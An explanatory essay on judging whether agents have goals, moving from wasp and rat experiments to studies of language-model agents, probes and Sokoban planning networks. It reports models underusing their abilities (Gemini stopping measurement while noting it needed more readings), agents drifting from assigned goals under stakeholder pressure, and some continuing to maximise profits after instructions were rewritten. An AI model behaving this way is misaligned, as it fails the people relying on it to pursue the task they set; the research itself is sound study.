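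The more errors an agent makes, the less reliably we can predict its behavior in new situations, and the lower its goal-directedness score. But uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can prevent us from predicting its behavior even when it makes no errors. In the medical example, the observer knew the goal exactly and the AI pursued it perfectly, yet the observer still could not predict its next choice. Similarly, an agent that always finds the exit in ordinary mazes may do something unexpected in a maze with moving walls, but this would not show that it had stopped wanting to get out.

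## Experiments on behaviour: flexibility, persistence and unused ability

Experimenters usually test for a specific goal, such as getting a food pellet or following a written instruction, so they can change the situation and check whether the behaviour changes as it would if the agent had that goal. The oldest method is to put an obstacle in the agent's way. Later experimenters made the reward worthless, or compared what an agent achieved with what it had already shown it could do.

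### Plasticity and persistence

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning minds, so that one definition would cover people, embryos and machines. Richard Braithwaite proposed *plasticity* in 1953, meaning that a system moves towards the same end in varied circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with *persistence*, meaning that internal adjustments keep a system on course when something disturbs it (Okasha, 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. An agent in a maze would be plastic if it could reach the exit from several starting points and by several routes, and persistent if it headed for the exit again after someone turned it round.

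Neither flexibility nor persistence requires the agent to choose well. An agent that turns right into a dead end, comes back and then turns left has shown persistence that a faultless run would not have revealed.

Flexibility and persistence are not enough to show that a system has a goal, because a marble in a bowl has both. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel added a further condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. An observer can exclude the marble in the same way as lightning, since "it rolls downhill" predicts its path as well as attributing a goal to it would.

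They also leave out too much. A salmon may swim back towards a home stream that has dried up, so it never reaches its goal by any route. People often pursue something only briefly, or give up after one setback, and nobody concludes that they never wanted it. Okasha argues that behaviour always leaves open which goal, if any, a process has, and that a definition should appeal to an inner state that represents the goal. Interpretationists would resist that conclusion, but they can accept his examples. Giving up early suggests that a person wanted something else more, but is poor evidence that they didn't want the thing at all.

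Even real flexibility can mislead an observer. Portia spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even though this takes the prey out of sight, and they seem to scan the ground before setting off. Okasha describes experiments showing that they steer at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in their field of vision, without any planning. This rule normally produces the most direct route, so someone who watched only successful hunts would think the spiders were planning.

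### The wasp that repeats its routine

The best-known example of persistence without flexibility is the behaviour of a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, before coming out and pulling it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes inside again. In the usual version of the story, she repeats this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in.

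The wasp corrects every disturbance, so she passes the persistence test. But if she wanted the cricket in the burrow and could work out how to get it there, she would eventually skip the check. A simple rule, "when the cricket is on the threshold, go inside", predicts the loop exactly. Persistence is therefore better evidence of a goal when the agent tries something different after its usual method fails.

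The story is much less reliable than the lesson drawn from it. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre got the same result from other wasps in that colony, but he also reported that wasps in a second colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Later writers left out the second colony's result, and Dennett retold the simple version over a period of thirty years.

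Other naturalists also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham moved an American wasp's grasshopper four times, and the next time the wasp pulled it in without checking the nest first. Walter Teschner found that wasps of one species repeated the routine no more than three or four times. One of his wasps kept losing her caterpillar down a steep slope. After six failures, she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

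In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test of 31 wasps, moving each wasp's prey to up to fifteen different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the nest all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be a reasonable precaution in the conditions where the wasps normally live. Some digger wasps need to go inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought that re-entering the nest was almost certainly a response to prey that can get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

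### Making the reward worthless

A rat that gets food by pressing a lever poses a similar problem. It may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or past rewards may have created a habit of pressing whenever the rat is in the box, without any thought of food. Both explanations predict the same pressing as long as the food stays attractive.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate them. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and also received a second kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made half the rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, which gave them an aversion to it. The other half acquired an aversion to the free food. Finally, every rat had access to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

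The rats that had come to dislike the lever food pressed less than the others. Illness alone could not explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. It was just as important that the final test delivered no food, because otherwise a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty. Instead, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is bad. This is very simple means-end reasoning, much like that of Dennett's mouse when it avoids the cat.

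Psychologists use a procedure called *outcome devaluation* to define the difference between a goal-directed action and a habit. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food that it would refuse to eat, the pressing is a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes many experiments in which rats responded to devaluation after moderate training but ignored it after very long training.

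Whether an action becomes a habit depends on how predictable the reward is, as well as on the amount of practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a tone sounded. They still responded to devaluation after more than 1,000 rewarded presses, although about 360 are enough to create a habit in other set-ups. Rats that earned food during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned it during only half the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain. He also reports that a surprising reward or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again.

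The test measures whether an animal changes its behaviour when the outcome loses its value, rather than how reliably it succeeds, since a habit can also be perfectly reliable. An animal that presses a lever clumsily but stops when the food turns bad would count as more goal-directed than one that presses flawlessly and doesn't stop.

A system that fails the test may still have the goal. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. After a single bout of illness, the rats did less of the second action but as much of the first. They did less of the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again and found that they now disliked it. Before that, a rat may have been acting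 on a false belief that it would enjoy the reward, rather than out of habit.

Experimenters still use devaluation, sometimes in a gentler form. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavour they had worked for or another one. Mice with limited training then pressed less for the flavour they had just had.

Dickinson later added a second requirement, that the animal can learn when a different action starts to produce the reward. Okasha thinks this is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what causes what. He doubts that anyone can write down exact behavioural criteria, because the link between behaviour and mental representation is too indirect.

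### Scoring an agent against its own abilities

Devaluation shows whether an animal's behaviour depends on the goal, but not whether the animal is doing its best. To judge that by Cherniak's standard, an observer has to test what the particular subject can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned such tests into a score. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

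GD = (actual result − random result) / (ceiling − random result)

The actual result is the model's average on a task, and the random result is the average for an agent that acts at random. The ceiling is the best average an agent with the model's measured abilities could achieve. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it uses its abilities fully. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, does not account for a system's abilities.

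In the simplest task, the agent has three, four or five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The agent does not know the heights, but it can measure any block an unlimited number of times. Each reading is off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so averaging several gives a better estimate. If two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm tall, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging sixteen readings of each reduces that to about one time in twenty.

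Suppose that there are five blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average, while the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model can measure well enough to find the two tallest every time, its ceiling is 17.5 cm. If its towers in fact average 16.5 cm, its score is

(16.5 − 15.0) / (17.5 − 15.0) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6

A second model is so bad at estimating heights that its best efforts would average only 15.5 cm. If its towers do average 15.5 cm, it scores 1, even though they are a centimetre shorter than the first model's. It makes more mistakes than the first model, but it couldn't have avoided them, so they aren't evidence that it isn't trying to build a tall tower.

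To find how well each model could do, Everitt and colleagues had it estimate only the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation 10,000 times for each task and setting. Each run added errors from that record to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights, and recorded the height of the tower they made.

The other three tasks involved building two towers so that the lower one was as tall as possible:

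- In one, the model knew the heights and only had to name the best arrangement. Separate tests measured how many arrangements it could think of, how accurately it could evaluate them and whether it could pick the best.
- In another, it also had to build the towers. A fifth of its actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
- The last combined everything, so the model had to measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it.

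Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was so small that it might have been due to chance.

The models failed most clearly at gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Some reduction makes sense, because a block that is obviously short does not need a second reading. But most of the models then failed to pick the best blocks, so they had stopped measuring too soon. On one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went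 ahead without them. On another, it measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower, so it was evidently able to use this method.

A model could do badly on a task and still get a high score if it did about as well as separate tests of its abilities predicted. This is why Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on planning and building two towers, though no model did the task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost flawless when they only had to build, but did no better than the others in the larger task, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model, at least on tasks with blocks.

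Everitt and colleagues also tested whether encouragement helped. In some runs of the two-block task they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", and in others they told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, the model did well below what it was capable of.

Two further checks measured persistence more directly. In the first, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down at a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores were generally more inclined to rebuild, though the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. The second check counted how many readings a model took when it only had to estimate one height. Each extra reading helps less than the one before, so the count measures how long the model keeps going as the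 benefit shrinks. The median count also rose with the score, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The second check has the same weakness as the story of the wasp. Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept requesting the same measurement, which looks like diligence if one only counts readings. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not distinguish habit from deliberate effort, and used the median to limit the effect of such runs.

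### Whether a low score means slackness

The score counts any gap between a model's separate skills and its overall performance as unused ability, but combining skills may itself be an ability. A cook who can make a sauce, roast a joint and boil vegetables may still fail to have them ready together, because coordinating them is harder than doing any one of them. A model might be able to estimate heights and build towers, but lose track of how accurate its estimates need to be while building. Its low score would then reflect a limit on its planning.

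Everitt and colleagues recognise that their method requires a model to understand how the subtasks fit together. They read the run records and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although some needed a nudge to see that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. This does not fully answer the objection, because knowing to measure first and build afterwards is easier than doing both well.

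They also tested whether the models did worse simply because the conversation got longer. They gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length is an unlikely explanation in most cases. But in the step-by-step version, the model also did not have to decide when to stop measuring and move on, so a model that was trying hard but coordinated its work badly would have improved too.

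In the encouragement experiment, the prompt closed only part of the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance and its ceiling. The improvement shows that the model had some unused ability. The remaining gap could be due to poor coordination or to slackness that the prompt did not overcome.

Another possibility is that a model has other goals besides the one in its instructions. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model trained this way might stop measuring early to finish sooner. Everitt and colleagues compare this with people and animals, who always weigh a goal against the effort it takes. On this explanation, the model does have the goal of building a tall tower, but the goal is too weak to make it take another twenty steps.

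The score can also be too high. The ceiling is based on how well a model did on the separate tests, so a model that took one careless reading in every test would have a low ceiling and could score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, which is plausible, but a high score could come from either a weak model or one that makes equally little effort on every task. They also excluded runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were occasional and came mostly from the smaller models, but wandering about without finishing might count against an agent's having the goal.

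Even with these problems, a score of 0.6 is no reason to deny that a model is trying to build a tall tower. The score is well above zero, so the instruction explains a good deal of what the model does. An observer who finds a shortfall should look for a further explanation, such as a competing goal or difficulty coordinating skills, and test it.

AI agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the scores of these eight models don't indicate how a current one would do. Newer models have also explored little in a different kind of test. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task in which the learner chooses which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models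 either stuck to the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly. However, the experiment tested how models choose their own goals, and a model that explores little when doing so might still work hard at a goal set by someone else.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

An agent that works hard at its task may still be diverted from it. Distractions can affect even short tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, irrelevant cues that resembled a goal biased the agent's moves. Over a long run, an agent also accumulates a record of its own actions and of other people's demands. *Goal drift* is a tendency to move away from the original goal over time.

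Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one aim at the expense of the other. Over the simulated quarters, the agent received news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These messages pushed it towards the other aim without directly telling it to change its goal.

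The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget that went into the right stocks, compared with a run without such pressure. A drop from 80 per cent to 60 per cent would give a score of 0.2. They tested four models with 20 different random set-ups. When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other aim, nearly eliminated the drift.

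In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profits for a while, as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch back to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. All the models were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

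Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so the length of the text was not the main problem. Drift grew when they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings and increased the number of those replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If so, the drifting agents resemble the overtrained rats, which kept repeating a well-practised action after the reason for it had gone.

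Such an agent may have changed its goal, or it may be pursuing the old one badly. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Models that had drifted further generally named the wrong goal more often. If an agent buys for profit and says its goal is profit, we can predict its next purchase better by assuming that its goal has changed than by assuming a long series of errors. An agent that names the right goal but fails to sell its old stocks is more likely to be making a mistake.

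Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others, using instructions that stated the goal very explicitly. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, stayed on its goal for all 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters and allowed to drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer run in which GPT-4o mini had been told to switch goals, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

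Many of the others had clearly identified the right goal. They put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. An observer who knew only their goal would have predicted their purchases correctly but would also have expected them to sell the low-emission stocks.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal imperfectly until the researchers specified that its investment budget included the stocks it already held. It had probably misunderstood what the goal required, so its earlier failure is poor evidence that it had a different goal. Results also depended on the setting. When the task was to order hospital patients by whether they had insurance, despite pressure to put the sickest first, most models recovered well from a queue that GPT-4o mini had let drift.

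One of Menon and colleagues' experiments comes close to a devaluation test. After an agent had spent 15 quarters maximising profits, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, like a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. The version of Claude that reasons at length usually switched.

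The comparison with rats is imperfect because the rats had learned for themselves that the food was bad. A model may not have noticed the new instructions, or may have taken 15 quarters of profit-seeking as better evidence of what its employer wanted. After the switch, the stakeholders also reversed their demands and began calling for profits in their messages. Repeating the experiment without those messages would show whether the agents continued out of habit or gave in to pressure.

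## Evidence from inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to separate an agent's goals from its mistakes in pursuing them. Neural networks offer another kind of evidence, because researchers can record every number a network computes and change those numbers while it runs.

### What a mechanistic criterion asks for

Representationalists hold that a system has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents an outcome and helps select actions that lead to it. A *mechanistic criterion* adds that changing the state should change the behaviour to match. If an experimenter altered the pattern of activity that represents the exit so that it represented the opposite corner of the maze, the agent should head for that corner.

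According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), most philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another rely on information, use, or both. A state carries information about the exit if it varies with the exit's location. The system uses the state to represent the exit if the state drives behaviour directed at the exit. The mechanistic criterion requires a state to meet both conditions.

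Information inside a system can't by itself show what the system's goals are, because it doesn't distinguish a goal from a belief. An agent told to avoid a square needs to know where the square is just as much as one told to reach it. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and even a complete proposition could be something it believes, aims at or merely supposes.

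When an agent takes a wrong turn, an experimenter can check whether the state that represents the exit was present and working on that run.

### Probes and interventions

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the network's internal activity. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from that activity. To test for information about where a maze's exit is, they might record a model's activity on a thousand mazes, label each recording "left" or "right" according to the exit's position, train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe does much better than chance on the test recordings, the activity carries information about the exit's position.

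The description of the maze also contains that information, so a powerful probe might compute the answer itself. Researchers guard against this by using simple probes, such as a *linear* probe, which only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They can also train a second probe on the raw input and check whether the probe trained on the network's activity does better.

Even when a probe can read information from a network, the network may not use that information. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of their bones, but children don't learn their age that way. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports that language models represent what a person is trying to do with a message more reliably than they act on it. For example, a model may respond to someone sharing a finished project by critiquing the code. In *Emergent Response Planning in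 LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted features of a model's whole answer, such as its length, from the model's activity on the prompt. That activity might contain a plan, or it might just reflect the prompt, since a request for a story predicts a long answer whether or not the model has planned one.

An *intervention* tests whether a system uses the information in its internal activity by changing that activity and observing the effect. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their probe could read from the network's activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity so that the probe read a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than the probe's accuracy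 alone.

Interventions can mislead too. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then tells people who want to see the tower to fly there. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit affected more than one sentence, but not everything that a change of belief would affect.

### A language-model agent on a grid

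Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes and interventions in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, a fairly small OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-20B, saw a whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and was told to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step it chose to go up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two squares. The agent made ten runs on each of 300 grids.

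Arghal and colleagues counted a move as right if it lay on a shortest route. The share of right moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. It was 100 per cent on grids without inner walls and 66.6 per cent in the mazes. The agent also did worse when it was further from the goal square, at least on the larger grids. On Cherniak's approach, we would expect an agent that wants to reach the square but has limited skill to make more errors as the task gets harder.

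The agent did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences, when the researchers rotated a grid, reflected it, flipped it along its diagonal or swapped the start with the goal. A habit such as "mostly go right" would have failed on the reflected grids, so the position of the goal explains the agent's moves better than a preference for a direction does.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal on every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up on 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were wrong. Three-quarters of those took it towards the key, but about half of all moves on an open grid bring an agent closer to any given square. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent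 collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids with no key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys lead to progress, and that this association sometimes competes with the instruction. The agent might then have a weak second goal of collecting keys, or it might treat the key as a step towards a door that isn't there. We can't tell which from its behaviour on these grids.

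The researchers gave up on a version in which most squares stayed hidden until the agent came near. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1 repeatedly returned to areas they had already explored and headed for dead ends they had already seen. The researchers could not tell whether such frequent failures came from a lack of skill or the lack of a goal.

### The map inside the agent

To find out whether the agent's wrong moves came from false beliefs about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before its written reasoning began. Given that activity and a square's coordinates, the probe classified the square as wall, open floor, agent or goal.

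A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and up to 75.7 per cent on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe got only 39.1 per cent right on grids of that size, so either the model stores the grid in a complicated form or the stronger probe computed part of the map itself. The decoded maps were blurred. The probe usually labelled the true goal square as the goal, but also several of its neighbours. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids, but the probe was less accurate with walls.

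Arghal and colleagues then worked out the shortest route on each decoded map and compared it with the agent's next move. If the goal is straight above the agent but the map puts it one column further right, a move to the right wastes a step on the real grid but follows a shortest route on the map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the map.

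| Grids | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls, all sizes | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

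If the decoded map is what the agent believes, these errors are not evidence that it lacks the goal. On Stalnaker's definition, an agent that steps right because it wrongly believes the goal is on the right still wants to reach it. An observer who saw only the moves would have to guess that the agent had this false belief, but the probe gives some independent evidence of it.

### How much of this chance could explain

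The figure of 57.9 per cent needs a baseline, because a map with the goal in an arbitrary place would also justify many wrong moves. Arghal and colleagues don't report one. On an open grid, one or two of the four possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square, so an arbitrary map would justify an arbitrary move a little under half the time. In a maze, only one move is right at each square, so an arbitrary map would justify a quarter of all moves, or up to half if the agent never walks into walls and has only two ways to go. The 37.4 per cent for mazes falls within that range.

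This comparison is too harsh because the decoded maps resemble the real grid. Wrong moves are by definition wrong on the real grid, so few of them should be right on a fairly accurate map unless its errors match the agent's. On the 15 × 15 grids, the study's figures imply that about one in six of the moves that were right on the real grid were wrong on the map. If the map's errors were unrelated to the agent's, the share of wrong moves that were right on the map should have been closer to one in six than to the 60 per cent in the table.

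The agent's wrong moves could match the probe's errors even if false beliefs didn't cause them. Where two routes are almost equally long, moving the goal by one square can change which is shorter. A careless agent is likely to go wrong in the same places, because the longer route looks nearly as good, and its mistake would then be the right move on a slightly inaccurate map. Researchers could check for this by moving the agent and the goal at random on the real grid, by the same distances as the probe's errors, and counting how many wrong moves become right. If more of the wrong moves are right on the probe's map, the excess would be the evidence for false beliefs.

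Another reason for caution is that the map predicted the agent's moves slightly worse than the real grid did, with an average of 82.5 per cent against 86.9. If the agent were acting on the map, the map should have predicted them better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower figure to forcing each blurred map to give one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right.

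The evidence for false beliefs is strongest on grids with few walls, where the map justified 88.4 per cent of wrong moves, although few moves were wrong. In the mazes, a third of all moves were wrong, and the map did not explain most of them. Bad planning is a more natural explanation there, because solving a maze requires a long search.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, using a second kind of probe to read the agent's next ten moves at once. The probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model's written reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do this about once in a thousand tries, but guessing the same direction five times would probably do better, because routes often run straight. Accuracy in reading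 the map fell from about 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards, which may mean that the model needs less detail once it has chosen a move.

Finally, they tried to change the agent's moves by *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run into another. Each pair of runs used 7 × 7 grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was and called for different moves. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer's activity at once did change it, but only when the activity was copied at the symbols that described the grid or just before the model gave its answer.

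The model may use its map despite the failures. It may hold the same information in many layers, so that the unaltered layers override the one the researchers changed. The successes are weak evidence that it does use the map, because copying everything the model has computed about a grid is close to giving it a different grid. The study therefore shows that the model contains information about the goal square and that its moves broadly fit that information, but not that the state the probe reads causes those moves.

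### Networks that plan in Sokoban

The causal evidence is much better for some smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained the networks by rewarding success, without building in a model of the game or a method of search. The networks still solve more puzzles if they get extra time before the first move, which suggests planning but doesn't establish it.

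Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that a model-free agent plans: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the paths improved as the network spent longer on a puzzle. Sometimes the network first formed an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one that did.

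Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never step here" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they changed. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in about 30 per cent of cases, so disturbing the short route was sometimes enough. When they changed the planned path of a box instead of the agent's own, they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

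An observer who saw only the altered runs would have thought that the agent planned badly, since it took the long way round when a shortcut was open. The observer would have been right, and the experimenters knew exactly what was wrong with the plan because they had introduced the flaw. They counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the puzzle, so the agent was still pursuing its goal after they changed its route.

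Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a similar network in more detail, without needing probes. They found 59 sets of numbers, which they call path channels, that hold the plan directly. A high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from one step to the next cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the two groups differ in size, they also did the same to 37 path channels picked at random, which cut it by 41.3 per cent. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent made the substituted move 86 per cent of the time.

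They could also see how the network builds a plan. It starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets, then extends both one square at a time until they meet. Walls put negative values in the path channels. These values spread back along a blocked segment and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. Where two segments conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

This knowledge explained one of the network's limits. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards and could not sustain plans over long distances. Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 board. If it had failed there because it lacked the goal of getting boxes onto targets, helping it sustain long plans would not have worked.

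The Sokoban networks come close to meeting the mechanistic criterion. Some of their channels represent the targets, and the networks build plans backwards from those targets and use them to select moves. However, the experimenters changed only the route. A more direct test of the goal would be to alter the channels so that they represent a target in a different place, and see whether the agent pushes its box there.

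### Planned rhymes

Language models show something similar on a small scale when they write verse. A model produces one word at a time, so it could write the second line of a couplet and choose a rhyme only at the end. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined this with *circuit tracing*. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this method replaces parts of a model with simpler ones that imitate them, then traces how recognisable features inside the simplified model affect one another and the word it produces. The researchers found that features for possible rhyme words shaped how the line developed.

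In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models for such planning by changing their internal activity. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which a model represents a later word at an earlier point in the text, from *backward planning*, in which it uses that representation to produce the words in between. They added a pattern of activity at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. This changed the rhyme, for example to one in "-ight", and also the words leading up to it.

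The change in the earlier words suggests that the model wrote towards the new ending. If only the last word had changed, the pattern might just have made some words more likely whenever the model needed a rhyme. The same method changed the answers to questions, along with the words before them. Maar and colleagues found such planning in models with as few as one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards.

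These models represent an outcome, the rhyme, in advance and choose words that lead to it. That is means-end reasoning over the length of a line. An agent that fixes a program over several hours would have to keep its goal for far longer, through many changes in its situation, and planning a rhyme is no evidence that a model can do so.

### Reading a system's goals

Chalmers wants researchers to extend such methods until they can recover all of a system's important beliefs and goals. He calls this *propositional interpretability*, because a belief or desire is an attitude to a proposition, such as the proposition that the exit is on the left. The project revives a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, of how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Davidson had allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour.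 Researchers have something close to complete physical knowledge of a neural network, though nobody has it of a person.

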